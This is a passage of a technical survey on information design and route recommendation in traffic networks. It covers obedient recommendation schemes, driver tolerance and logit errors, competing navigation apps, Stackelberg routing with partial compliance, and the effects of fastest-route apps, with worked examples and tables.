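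A public announcement doesn't help either, however vague it is. If it leaves all the drivers believing that B is clear with probability $p$, they expect B to take $x+1-p$ hours. A share $p$ of them then takes B, and the expected trip is one hour whatever $p$ is. Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como (2023), in *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, study private recommendations because public signals, including full disclosure, are known to fall short of the optimum.

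At the system optimum, half the drivers take B when it is clear and nobody takes it when it is blocked. Average travel time is 0.75 hours on clear days and 1 hour on blocked days, or 0.875 hours overall. An adviser who recommends these routes sends half the drivers to A on clear days and all of them on blocked days. A driver told to take A therefore believes that B is clear with probability 1/3. B would take half an hour if clear and an hour if blocked, so its expected time is 5/6 of an hour. A takes an hour, so the driver expects to save ten minutes by disobeying.

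This happens because the driver risks nothing by disobeying. The blocked road takes exactly as long as A when nobody is on it. To make disobedience risky, the adviser has to slow the blocked road down by sending some drivers onto it.

Let $u$ be the share of drivers on A when B is clear, and $v$ the share on B when it is blocked. A driver who ignores a recommendation to take A saves $u$ hours if B is clear and loses $v$ hours if it is blocked. The two cases have weights $u$ and $1-v$, so the obedience constraint is

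$$u^2\le v(1-v).$$

Average travel time is $1-\tfrac12(u-u^2-v^2)$. When the constraint holds with equality, this becomes $1-\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{v(1-v)}-v\big)$, which is lowest at $v=(2-\sqrt2)/4$. The adviser should therefore put about 65% of drivers on B when it is clear and 15% when it is blocked, and the average trip takes about 0.896 hours. Varying these shares at random wouldn't shorten the average trip.

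When road B is blocked, the 15% of drivers sent there take 69 minutes. They follow the advice because a recommendation to take B usually means that it is clear, so they expect a trip of about 44 minutes. Drivers told to take A spend an hour and expect B to take an hour too. If the adviser picks drivers afresh each day, everyone gains in the long run.

| Advice | Share on B when clear | Share on B when blocked | Average trip (hours) |
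|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Full information | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Best obedient recommendations | 65% | 15% | 0.896 |
| System-optimal recommendations, drivers free to disobey | 60% | 20% | 0.900 |
| System-optimal recommendations, everyone obeys | 50% | 0% | 0.875 |

The fourth row shows what happens if the adviser ignores the constraint and recommends the system optimum anyway. Drivers told to take A start switching to B, which slows B. Once a fifth of them have switched, B would take the others an hour on average, so they stay on A. The average trip is then 0.9 hours, only about 0.004 hours longer than under the scheme that respects the constraint. Disobedience reduces the benefit of the advice but doesn't eliminate it, because even drivers who disobey learn something about the roads from it.

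Cianfanelli and colleagues found that, on two parallel roads, the optimum is easier to reach when the uncertain travel times vary more. Likewise, if the blockage in the example added 75 minutes or more instead of 60, a driver advised to take A would no longer expect to gain by taking B, and everybody would follow the system-optimal recommendations. Ambrogio and colleagues extend the conditions for reaching the optimum to other networks with linear latencies, as long as the traffic on each road determines how many drivers take each route. Their general conditions are hard to interpret, and their simpler ones become more restrictive as the class of networks widens.

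### Tolerant drivers and public announcements

Drivers who don't switch routes for a small saving are easier to advise. If drivers in the example ignored savings of up to ten minutes, they would follow the system-optimal recommendations, and the average trip would take 0.875 hours. If they ignored savings of only up to five minutes, the best scheme would put about 57% of them on B when it is clear and 7% when it is blocked. The average trip would then take 0.881 hours, closing three quarters of the gap to the system optimum.

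These figures are based on the assumption that a tolerant driver obeys whenever disobeying would save less than the tolerance. This assumption is convenient, because such a driver would be equally content to disobey. Massicot and Langbort point out that the revelation principle fails for drivers who don't exactly minimise their travel time.

Massicot and Langbort make the opposite assumption. Their adviser can only make public announcements, and judges each announcement by the worst traffic pattern that drivers' tolerance allows. When the tolerance is small, the adviser loses little by treating drivers as perfectly rational. For larger tolerances, they found no general rule for how much to reveal.

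If the tolerance is so large that drivers would accept any route, revealing nothing is best. Such drivers may form the worst possible traffic pattern whatever they know, and an announcement would only let them form a different worst pattern for each state of the roads.

In another case, the adviser should reveal more as drivers' tolerance grows. One of two roads takes either $1.6+x/5$ hours or a fixed two hours, with equal probability. The best policy is to reveal nothing if the tolerance is below about 1.7 minutes, part of the truth between 1.7 and 5.3 minutes, and everything between 5.3 and six minutes, the highest tolerance in the analysis. With no tolerance, the average trip takes 1.833 hours if the adviser reveals nothing and 1.857 hours if it reveals everything. With a tolerance of six minutes, the worst-case average is 1.9 hours if it reveals nothing and 1.871 hours if it reveals everything.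 Disclosure helps because the average trip can't exceed two hours when drivers know that the road takes two hours, however tolerant they are.

An adviser who misjudges the drivers' tolerance can therefore make their trips longer. If the adviser assumes a tolerance of six minutes and reveals everything, but the drivers are perfectly rational, they take 1.857 hours, compared with 1.833 if the adviser had revealed nothing. In a third example, full disclosure is best only for a middle range of tolerances.

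### Drivers who respond with random errors

A driver who follows the logit model has some chance of choosing every route, so a recommendation can only change the odds. This weakens the best obedient scheme in particular, because drivers who are told to take A expect the two roads to take equally long. A perfectly rational driver would be willing to obey, but a logit driver would take B half the time, and somewhat less often once the resulting traffic slows B down.

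The table compares the two kinds of driver in the example. The logit drivers have a sensitivity of 10 per hour. They update their beliefs correctly after each recommendation and are not otherwise influenced by it.

| Advice | Average trip, perfectly rational drivers (hours) | Average trip, logit drivers (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Full information | 1 | 0.945 |
| Best obedient recommendations for rational drivers | 0.896 | 0.939 |
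| System-optimal recommendations | 0.900 | 0.931 |

With full information, logit drivers do better than rational ones because their errors keep some of them off B when it is clear. For logit drivers, the scheme that was best for rational drivers is hardly better than telling everyone the truth. The system-optimal recommendations, which some rational drivers would refuse, work slightly better than both. An adviser who expects errors should therefore design for them instead of using only recommendations that rational drivers would follow.

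Sanga, Nadendla and Das (2022), in *Maximizing Social Welfare in Selfish Multi-Modal Routing using Strategic Information Design*, attempt this for travellers who can drive, take the metro or walk. The adviser first chooses what to tell each traveller about future traffic, and the travellers respond with logit errors. The researchers work out how travellers would respond to each possible message, then look for the message that gives the highest social welfare. The search may stop at a message that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

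In a simulation of three travellers, this method lowered the cost to the system, a weighted sum of travel time and carbon monoxide emissions, by about 14% compared with ordinary shortest-path advice. The travellers' own average cost stayed the same. The reduction reached 45% when the method aimed only to lower emissions. Much of this gain may have come from the choice of comparison, because the shortest-path advice was based only on travel time. In another test, the method steered travellers to the socially best route on two thirds of the journeys.

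The computation time also grows too fast for practical use. In a simulation with 30 travellers, computing the advice took a quarter of a second for one of them, about two seconds for three, and 15 minutes for four.

### Competing apps

This section has so far assumed one adviser who wants to reduce everyone's travel time, but real drivers use several apps, each with its own customers. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) models apps that each try to minimise the total travel time of their own users. Each app serves a fixed group of drivers, who can't change apps but may take any route they like. The state of the roads is certain, so the apps can improve on user equilibrium only because of drivers' tolerance.

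Each app may choose its recommendations at random, independently of the others. Let $f$ be the resulting traffic and $C_r(f)$ the time that route $r$ takes. The obedience constraint now includes an absolute tolerance $\varepsilon$. For every route $r$ that app $k$ recommends and every alternative $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,C_r(f)-C_q(f)\mid \text{app } k \text{ recommends } r\,\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

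In a fragmented obedient equilibrium, every app satisfies this constraint, and no app could shorten its own users' total travel time by switching to another obedient policy while its rivals keep theirs. Wang and Anastasopoulos prove that such an equilibrium exists under a technical condition, roughly that a small change in the rivals' policies never suddenly rules out an obedient policy. They assume this condition rather than deriving it from the model.

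Linear latencies make an equilibrium easier to find. An app can choose any probability distribution over traffic patterns, but only two sets of numbers then matter: the mean traffic $m_r$ that it sends along each route, and the mean products $Q_{rj}$ of its traffic on routes $r$ and $j$. The app's total travel time is a sum of products of traffic on different routes, plus terms proportional to the traffic on a single route, so its average depends only on these numbers, as does the obedience constraint. Because the apps randomise independently, rivals matter only through their mean traffic.

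Each app can therefore choose the moments $m$ and $Q$ instead of a whole distribution, and its objective and constraints are linear in them. *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* (2020), by Zhu and Savla, had used moments similarly for a single adviser and uncertain road conditions.

The app has to choose moments that some real distribution can produce. With up to four routes, such a distribution exists if all entries of $Q$ are non-negative, each row $r$ adds up to the app's total traffic times $m_r$, and $Q$ is positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the app's route flows has a negative mean square. The resulting problem is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve. With more than four routes, the program may return moments that no set of recommendations could produce.

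Wang and Anastasopoulos tested the method on a version of Braess's network in which the two constant roads take 0.75 hours each, and divided the traffic equally among two, four or eight apps. A trip takes 1.25 hours at the optimum, where nobody uses the free link, and 1.5 hours at user equilibrium, where half the drivers use it. The table gives the average trip time in hours, with a single adviser for comparison.

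| Tolerance | One adviser | Two apps | Four apps | Eight apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 hours (3 minutes) | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.25 hours (15 minutes) | About 1.25 | About 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.389 |

With a tolerance of three minutes, the number of apps makes no difference because obedience is the binding limit. If a share $y$ of drivers uses the link and the rest divide evenly, an outer route takes $0.75-(1+y)/2$ hours longer than the route over the link. This difference stays within three minutes only if at least 40% of drivers use the link. At 40%, the average trip takes 1.43 hours.

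With a tolerance of 15 minutes, drivers would accept the optimum, but four or eight apps don't recommend it. Their users would gain from using the link, and the apps ignore most of the delay that this causes, because it falls on other apps' customers. The numbers follow from a short calculation for $K$ identical apps that don't randomise. An app with a share $1/K$ of the traffic counts only that share of the delay that its users cause. It keeps sending drivers over the link until

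$$\tfrac12(1+y)\left(1+\tfrac1K\right)=0.75.$$

With two apps, nobody uses the link. With four, 20% of drivers use it, which gives the table's average of 1.32 hours, and with eight, 33% do, which gives 1.389 hours. As the number of apps grows, traffic approaches user equilibrium. More tolerance doesn't help beyond a certain point, and the gaps remained even when drivers would accept any recommendation.

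One network can't establish a general rule, and Wang and Anastasopoulos don't claim one. They also haven't proved that their procedure always finds an equilibrium. It starts from initial policies and updates each app's policy in turn in response to the others. In this example, three different starting points led to nearly the same result. The model also leaves out competition for customers, so it doesn't account for users who might leave an app because a rival would give them faster routes.

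### What drivers must believe

All these models assume that drivers know a good deal about the adviser, rather than every travel time. In Ambrogio and colleagues' model, drivers know the probability of each road state and the rule that turns states into recommendations. They must also apply Bayes' rule correctly and expect everyone else to follow their recommendations.

*Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (Hu and Ferguson, 2026) relaxes the assumption that drivers have the right probabilities and examines how far their beliefs can differ from the adviser's before someone disobeys. The best obedient scheme in the example above leaves no margin for such differences. Drivers told to take A are exactly indifferent, so anyone who thinks B is clear even slightly more than half the time will ignore the recommendation.

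The adviser can allow for differences in drivers' beliefs. If drivers' estimates of the chance that B is clear range from 40% to 60%, the best scheme that they would all follow sends about 70% of them to B when it is clear and 16% when it is blocked. This raises the average trip from 0.896 to 0.908 hours. Hu and Ferguson prove that, on parallel roads with linear latencies, widening the range of beliefs never reduces the lowest total travel time the adviser can achieve.

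A self-interested driver would follow advice that recommends the user equilibrium of the actual state, whatever probabilities the driver assigns to the states, because nobody gains by disobeying in any of them. In the example, however, this amounts to giving drivers full information, and the average trip takes an hour.

If the adviser can't recommend those equilibria, there may be no advice that every driver would follow. Hu and Ferguson simulated 100 random networks with five roads and five states, where the adviser could choose from only six traffic patterns. They kept the networks where such advice existed when every driver shared the adviser's beliefs. As drivers' beliefs became more varied, the loss from keeping everyone obedient grew, and in some of these networks no such advice remained.

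It is less clear how drivers would learn the adviser's rule. *Convergence in a Repeated Non-atomic Routing Game with Partial Signaling* (2022) examines how a driver could judge from experience whether obeying is worthwhile. The paper calls it naive to answer that drivers follow every recommendation until they have enough evidence to decide. In the example, drivers who always obey would never get that evidence, because whenever they are told to take A, their trip takes an hour and they don't find out how long B would have taken.

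Drivers must also trust the adviser to follow the rule. On a blocked day, the adviser could reduce total travel time by sending nobody to B. But if it did this regularly, drivers told to take A could ignore the advice without risk, and those who noticed would start to do so. The scheme works only if drivers are confident that the adviser will send 15% of them to B even when it knows B is blocked.

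## What changes when only some drivers follow system-optimal advice

An adviser who recommends only routes that self-interested drivers would accept often cannot reach the system optimum. The adviser can instead recommend the system-optimal routes and rely on drivers who are willing to take a slower route to benefit others.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of drivers who follow system-optimal advice. The same $\alpha$ can reduce total travel time a lot or not at all, depending on how the other drivers respond.

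### The same steered share with different results

Pigou's network, where everybody takes the variable road at user equilibrium, is easy to improve. Suppose the adviser sends a share $\alpha$ to the constant road, which takes an hour, and the other drivers are selfish. They stay on the variable road, which is now even faster, and total travel time is

$$(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha \quad\text{for } \alpha\le\tfrac12.$$

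Steering 20% of drivers lowers total travel time from 1 to 0.84, which achieves almost two thirds of the largest possible saving. Steering 50% lowers it to 0.75, the optimum.

If the constant road instead takes half an hour, half the drivers use each road at user equilibrium, and every trip takes half an hour. The optimum puts only a quarter of them on the variable road, which lowers total travel time from 0.5 to 0.4375. The adviser again sends a share $\alpha$ of drivers to the constant road. As this makes the variable road faster, selfish drivers on the constant road switch to it until both roads take half an hour again. Total travel time therefore doesn't change until $\alpha$ passes 50%. Beyond that point, every selfish driver is already on the variable road, so none are left to switch. The total is then $(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha/2$, which reaches the optimum when $\alpha$ is 75%.

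The result is different if the other drivers choose by habit. On the same two roads, suppose they stay evenly split whatever happens, and the steered drivers come equally from both roads. The variable road then carries $(1-\alpha)/2$ of the traffic, and total travel time is

$$\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\right)^2+\frac{1+\alpha}{4}.$$

This falls as soon as anyone follows the advice, and it reaches the optimum at 50%.

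If drivers use an app on 60% of trips and follow its advice half the time, roughly the compliance rate that Wilmink and colleagues measured in Amsterdam, the advice steers 30% of trips. Suppose one road takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of drivers use it, and the other always takes half an hour. Steering 30% of drivers then saves no time if the rest selfishly choose the faster road, but achieves 84% of the possible saving if the rest keep to their usual roads.

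| Travel times of the two roads | What the other drivers do | Total without advice | Total with 30% steered | Steered share that reaches the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and 1 hour | Take the fastest road | 1 | 0.79 | 50% |
| $x$ and half an hour | Take the fastest road | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| $x$ and half an hour | Start evenly split and ignore savings of up to 3 minutes | 0.5 | 0.4775 | 75% |
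| $x$ and half an hour | Keep an even split from habit | 0.5 | 0.4475 | 50% |
| $x$ and half an hour | Take the road that is fastest when empty | 1 | 0.64 | 75% |

Real traffic contains both selfish and habitual drivers, and on these roads one selfish driver is enough to offset each driver steered by the advice. Suppose 30% of drivers are steered to the half-hour road, 40% split evenly between the two roads out of habit, and 30% are selfish. The habitual drivers put 20% of the traffic on the variable road, and the selfish drivers add another 30%, which brings that road's share back to half.

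Drivers may also choose routes more selfishly over time. With 30% steered and the rest choosing by habit, the variable road is nine minutes faster than the other. Some commuters will eventually discover this, so a trial of a few weeks could show a saving that later shrinks. The saving may not disappear, since many Minneapolis commuters stayed on their old routes after the bridge reopened.

The effect of the advice also depends on which drivers the adviser steers. Steering only drivers who already use the half-hour road would change nothing. If the adviser knew everyone's usual road and could persuade only regular users of the variable road to move, steering 25% of drivers would be enough to reach the optimum.

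### Stackelberg routing

Game theorists call this problem Stackelberg routing, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves before the others. A leader fixes the routes of a share $\alpha$ of the traffic. The remaining drivers, called "followers" even though they don't follow the advice, then settle into a user equilibrium among themselves. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) describes the leader as anticipating their selfish response.

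The standard theorems assume that the steered drivers always obey and that all other drivers know the travel times and take the fastest route. Some recent models of navigation advice make the same assumption about drivers who don't comply. One is *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (2025), which warns that these drivers may congest the main roads.

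Roughgarden proposed two simple strategies for the leader. Both start by computing the system optimum for all the traffic.

- *Scale* sends the steered drivers along the optimal routes in the optimal proportions.
- *Largest latency first* fills the slowest of the optimal routes, then the next slowest, until it runs out of steered drivers. It leaves the fast routes to the selfish drivers, who would take them anyway.

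When one road takes $x$ hours and the other takes half an hour, Scale sends a quarter of the steered drivers to the variable road, so it has no effect until the steered share passes two thirds. It reaches the optimum only when everyone complies. The Largest Latency First strategy sends all the steered drivers to the half-hour road, as in the calculations above.

*Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) summarises Roughgarden's guarantees for the largest-latency-first strategy on parallel roads. Total travel time is at most $4/(3+\alpha)$ times the optimum if latencies are linear, and at most $1/\alpha$ times for latencies of any shape. Without a leader, no such limit exists for latencies of any shape.

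A slightly weaker bound of $1+1/\alpha$ has a short proof. Let total traffic be 1 and let $C^*$ be the total travel time at the optimum.

1. The steered drivers fill the roads that are slowest at the optimum. Let $D$ be the optimal travel time of the slowest road that still has room, meaning less steered traffic than the optimum puts there. Every steered driver is on a road that takes at least $D$ at the optimum, so $\alpha D\le C^*$.
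2. The selfish drivers are exactly numerous enough to fill the remaining room. They can't overfill every road that has room, so at least one of these roads ends up with no more than its optimal traffic and takes at most $D$. Selfish drivers choose the fastest road, so none of them travels for longer than $D$.
3. Any road with more than its optimal traffic must have selfish drivers on it, and so takes at most $D$. Together these roads add at most $D\le C^*/\alpha$ to the total. The other roads have at most their optimal traffic and add at most $C^*$.

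Swamy's *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games* gives a more useful bound for latencies that are neither linear nor arbitrarily steep. If $\rho$ is the price of anarchy for a given type of latency function and the leader steers a fraction $\alpha$ of drivers, the leader can bring the ratio down to $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\rho$ on parallel roads. For the degree-four latencies that planners usually use, steering 30% of drivers lowers the worst case from 2.15 to 1.81.

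These guarantees improve with every additional steered driver, but actual travel time need not. On the roads that take $x$ hours and half an hour, travel time is $8/7$ of the optimum without any advice and stays there until 50% of drivers are steered. Roughgarden's linear bound falls from $4/3$ to $8/7$ over the same range, so a falling bound doesn't imply that drivers save time.

### How many drivers are enough

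Sharma and Williamson (2009), in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, asked how much traffic a leader must control to make total travel time strictly lower than at user equilibrium. On parallel roads, the leader changes nothing unless it puts more traffic on at least one road than that road carries at equilibrium, because otherwise the selfish drivers fill every road to its equilibrium level. In Pigou's network, the constant road is empty at equilibrium, so steering even one driver onto it puts it above its equilibrium level. When the constant road takes half an hour, it carries half the traffic at equilibrium, so the threshold is 50%.

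Reaching the optimum takes more drivers. Sharon, Albert and colleagues (2017), in *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents*, turned the question round and asked how many selfish drivers the optimum can accommodate. A selfish driver fits in only on a route that meets two conditions at the optimum:

- No other route between the same places is faster, or the driver would leave.
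- No other route has a lower marginal cost, which is the driver's own time plus the delay imposed on others. Otherwise the route wouldn't be part of an optimal pattern.

When one road takes $x$ hours and the other takes half an hour, only the variable road meets both conditions. It carries a quarter of the traffic at the optimum, so at most 25% of drivers can be selfish and at least 75% must comply. For a whole network, Sharon and colleagues find the largest selfish share with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. In several large, realistic networks, reaching the optimum required between 13% and 54% of drivers to comply.

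A steered share of 30% is within that range, but it might not be enough even in a network that needs only 13%. The calculation assumes that compliant drivers are on the journeys where they are needed, which may not be true of an app's compliant users. The required share may also be low partly because the fastest route is already system-optimal on many journeys, so selfish drivers do no harm there.

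When too few drivers comply to reach the optimum, finding the leader's best strategy is NP-hard even for parallel roads with linear latencies, as Roughgarden proved, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. But Bonifaci and colleagues show that with linear latencies, the simple Scale strategy comes within 12% of the best strategy's total travel time on any network. An adviser can also learn how likely drivers are to comply and account for this in its advice, as in *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025).

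### Networks where steering can backfire

Swamy extended the bound of $1+1/\alpha$ from parallel roads to series-parallel networks with a single origin and destination. The bound holds for latency functions of any shape, again assuming that drivers who don't follow the advice choose routes selfishly. If 30% of drivers follow it ($\alpha = 0.3$), total travel time is at most about 4.3 times the optimum, regardless of the network's size.

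No such guarantee holds for networks in general. Bonifaci and colleagues construct networks where the ratio grows in proportion to the size of the network whatever the leader does, even if only a small fixed share of drivers is selfish. Their basic example has many groups of travellers with different origins and destinations. The leader cannot fully control every group, and in any group it doesn't fully control, the selfish drivers gain by taking a route that delays another group.

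The construction depends on specially chosen latency functions. If the latencies are of a fixed type, such as polynomials of a given degree, Swamy's bounds for general networks still fall steadily from the ordinary price of anarchy to 1 as the steered share rises. For latencies of any shape, Bonifaci and colleagues also show that a leader who steers a share $\alpha$ of the traffic can keep total travel time below that of optimally routed traffic $1+\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ times as large. With nobody steered, the factor is 2, which is the older result of Roughgarden and Tardos. With 30% steered, it is 1.84.

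The effect of unselfish routing depends as much on how unselfishness is distributed among drivers as on its total amount. Bonifaci and colleagues cite a result by Chen and Kempe in which every driver gives some weight $\beta$ to the average travel time of all drivers. The ratio of equilibrium travel time to the optimum is then at most $1/\beta$ on any network, for a broad class of latency functions. If some drivers are entirely selfish, no such limit exists, even if all the others are entirely altruistic.

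Altruistic drivers reduce total travel time in series-parallel networks but can increase it in others, according to Hill and Brown's *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024). Massicot and Langbort's Wheatstone network illustrates how such an increase can occur.

At user equilibrium, half the drivers use each outer route, nobody uses the zero-time link between the two variable roads, and every trip takes an hour. If we add a separate road that always takes 66 minutes, selfish drivers ignore it. But each driver on an outer route also delays others by a total of half an hour, so an altruist would take the separate road.

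Suppose 20% of drivers altruistically leave the original network for a route that takes six minutes longer. The variable roads become faster, which makes the route over the link the quickest, and selfish drivers switch to it until each variable road again carries half of all drivers. Everyone on the original network still travels for an hour, so the altruists' longer trips shorten no one else's and raise total travel time from 1 to 1.02. Without the link, the same sacrifice would cut the other drivers' trips to 54 minutes and the total to 0.94.

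An adviser could cause this harm by recommending the system optimum, which sends 40% of drivers to the separate road and has a total of 0.92. If only half of those drivers complied and everyone else chose selfishly, the total would again be 1.02, which is worse than with no advice.

### Drivers who ignore congestion

Karakostas, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *On the degradation of performance for traffic networks with oblivious users*, studied a different mixture, made up of oblivious and selfish drivers. The oblivious drivers ignore congestion and take the route that would be quickest on empty roads, for instance because they chose it from a map. Nobody follows system-optimal advice, so $\sigma$ here is the share of oblivious drivers, not the share steered by advice.

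Kim (2008), in *Game Theoretical Analysis for Selfish Routing with Oblivious Users*, works out what happens on parallel roads with strictly increasing linear latencies. As long as the oblivious drivers don't exceed the equilibrium traffic on their favourite road, they make no difference, because selfish drivers leave room for them. The ratio to the optimum is then at most $4/3$, as usual. If there are more of them, no selfish driver uses that road, and the ratio is at most

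$$(1-\sigma)\,\frac{C(x)}{C(y)}+\sigma\max\{1,\sigma r\},$$

where $C(x)$ is total travel time at user equilibrium and $C(y)$ is the optimum. The number $r$ measures how much more steeply the favourite road congests than the others. It is the sum, over the roads that the optimum uses, of the favourite road's slope divided by that road's slope. No bound could depend on $\sigma$ alone, because the road that looks best when empty may jam arbitrarily badly.

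When drivers respond selfishly, they defeat system-optimal advice, but they also protect traffic from other people's mistakes. Suppose one road takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of drivers use it, and the other always takes half an hour. Up to half the drivers can take the variable road regardless of traffic without lengthening anyone's trip, because the rest adjust. If 80% do, total travel time rises from 0.5 to 0.74. Po, Yeung and Saad (2020), in *The Futility of Being Selfish*, likewise found that a small share of selfish route choices can improve performance.

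Advice helps most when there are no selfish drivers to correct other drivers' mistakes. If everybody on these two roads ignores congestion, they all take the variable road, which then takes an hour. Steering 30% of them to the half-hour road cuts total travel time from 1 to 0.64 and halves the steered drivers' own travel time. These drivers don't have to be altruistic to follow the advice, because fastest-route advice would send them the same way.

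### Who takes the slow road

When the other drivers do respond to congestion, the steered drivers usually end up with longer trips than the others. In Pigou's network with 20% steered, the others' trips fall from 60 minutes to 48, while the steered drivers' trips still take 60. Each steered driver could save 12 minutes by ignoring the advice. In other networks, the steered drivers' trips take longer than before the advice. In *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair*, Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025) give an example with three drivers who each travel for five minutes at user equilibrium. Coordination lowers the average to four minutes, but one driver then travels for six minutes and the other two for three.

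This gives the drivers whose cooperation matters most a reason to stop cooperating, and even a few departures can wipe out much of the saving. Suppose the two roads take $x$ hours and half an hour, with 30% of drivers steered and the rest choosing by habit. If half the steered drivers move to the variable road, its traffic returns to the old level and the whole saving disappears, although 15% of all drivers are still following the advice.

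Hoffmann and colleagues propose that drivers take turns using the longer routes. In their example, each driver takes a three-minute route on two days and the six-minute route on the third, so everyone averages four minutes and traffic is optimal every day. They prove that a rotation like this always exists for drivers who make the same journey, though it can be long. In a simulation of Barcelona, rotation preserved the optimum's saving of 670 vehicle-hours. The median cycle lasted 11 days, but 5% of cycles took more than 90. A simpler rule gives the longer routes each day to the drivers who have done best so far. In Barcelona, Anaheim and Sioux Falls, it removed over 93% of the initial inequality within ten days.

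The scheme is designed for connected self-driving cars that all comply, although Hoffmann and colleagues think it could work with ordinary cars. With partial compliance, it divides the slow trips only among the drivers who accept it. Suppose 30% of drivers in Pigou's network comply and each takes the slow road every other day. Only 15% of all drivers are then on it each day, and total travel time is 0.87, compared with 0.79 if all the compliant drivers took it every day. The compliant drivers average 55.5 minutes and everyone else 51. If 80% comply, the adviser can rotate them and still reach the optimum. They then average about 49 minutes, while the other 20% of drivers take 30 minutes every day.

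Hoffmann and colleagues argue that compliance could reach 100% even without penalties, because every driver does better under the scheme than at user equilibrium. User equilibrium is the right comparison for drivers who think the scheme would collapse if they left. But a commuter who expects the scheme to continue without them does even better by leaving, and expelling them is no punishment if drivers outside the scheme can use the fast road every day.

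A participant large enough to influence the others can sometimes gain from altruism. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (Azad and Musacchio, 2011) considers two large users of a network, each with its own direct road. Each can relieve its own road by diverting traffic onto the other's, but when both do this, both lose heavily. If one credibly commits to taking the other's costs into account, the other changes its behaviour too, and the altruist can end up better off. A delivery company might make such a commitment, but a single commuter is too small to change how others drive.

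Advisers can also limit what they ask of each driver. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) simulates a main road with a bypass, where a controller diverts vehicles to keep the number on the main road near a target. With a target of 30 vehicles, diverted drivers had a reasonably high chance of a shorter trip than those who stayed, so the diversion was fair to them. A target of 25 brought average travel time closer to the optimum, but diverted drivers could justifiably feel cheated.

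The Amsterdam trial was cautious, accepting at most about three extra minutes per trip. Wilmink and colleagues steered too small a share of drivers to measure any effect on traffic, so the trial does not establish whether this was enough to relieve congestion.

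## What happens as more drivers follow fastest-route advice

Commercial navigation apps mostly recommend the fastest route, which would change nothing if all drivers already knew the travel times and acted on them. But many drivers choose by habit or misjudge travel times, and each one who starts following an accurate app moves traffic closer to user equilibrium. Whether this reduces total travel time depends on how traffic was distributed across routes before.

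### From habit towards user equilibrium

Suppose again that one road takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of drivers use it, and the other always takes half an hour. The average trip then takes 30 minutes at user equilibrium and 26.25 minutes at the system optimum.

Now suppose that drivers without the app keep to their usual roads, while the app always has accurate current travel times and its users always follow its advice. The same share of each road's usual drivers use the app. The table shows the average trip time in minutes across all drivers, for three usual splits of traffic between the two roads.

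| Share on the variable road from habit | No users | 10% use the app | 20% | 30% | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44.4 | 39.5 | 35.4 | 32.0 | 30 |
| 25% | 26.25 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 29.3 | 30 |
| 10% | 27.6 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 30 |

In the first row, too many drivers take the variable road out of habit, and the app relieves the crowding. In the second, drivers' habits happen to produce the system optimum, and the app moves traffic away from that optimum by sending users to the faster road until it is no longer faster. In the third, the first users improve traffic and later ones make it worse. Once the two roads take equally long, additional users make no difference.

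The app's users can save time even when the average trip across all drivers gets longer. In the second row, where 20% of drivers use the app, users' trips take 24 minutes, 9% less than their average before. The other drivers' average rises from 26.25 to 28.5 minutes because some of them share the variable road with the app users who have switched to it. Once half of all drivers use the app, its users' trips also take longer than they did before anyone had it.

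### Google's estimate for Salt Lake City

In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Cabannes and colleagues report savings only for users. They simulated traffic in Salt Lake City from 7am to 7pm on a day in December 2020, with 82,500 to 137,000 trips an hour. In the baseline, vehicles followed routes from Google users' location histories. The researchers then randomly picked as many vehicles as had requested directions from Google Maps in that period and gave each the fastest route at its departure time. They do not report what share of traffic these vehicles made up. All other vehicles kept their baseline routes, like the habitual drivers in the example.

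Users saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions on average. Those whose route changed saved 12.5% and 3.4%, which suggests that about half the users were already on the recommended route.

The simulation does not show whether traffic as a whole got faster. Users who left a crowded road would have sped up the drivers who stayed on it, but users who joined a quiet road would have slowed traffic there. The estimate of how much time users saved assumes that they always follow the app's advice, which overstates the saving, but some baseline drivers were probably already using the app, which understates it.

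Traffic was light because of the pandemic, and there was no morning peak. Arora and colleagues expect larger savings as congestion returns. That is plausible if congestion creates more slow routes to avoid, but users also delay each other more in heavier traffic.

### More users on fewer roads

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. They raised the share of vehicles following a service from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, with ten runs at each step.

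Non-users in these simulations make random errors. For each non-user's vehicle, the researchers multiplied the travel time on every road by a random number between 1 and 5, then sent the vehicle along the route that looked fastest. This spreads non-users over many roads, whereas a navigation service tends to give similar trips similar routes.

| City | Fall in the number of road segments used, from no users to all | Share of emissions on major roads, no users | Share of emissions on major roads, all users |
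|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% | 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% | 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | 26% | 34% |

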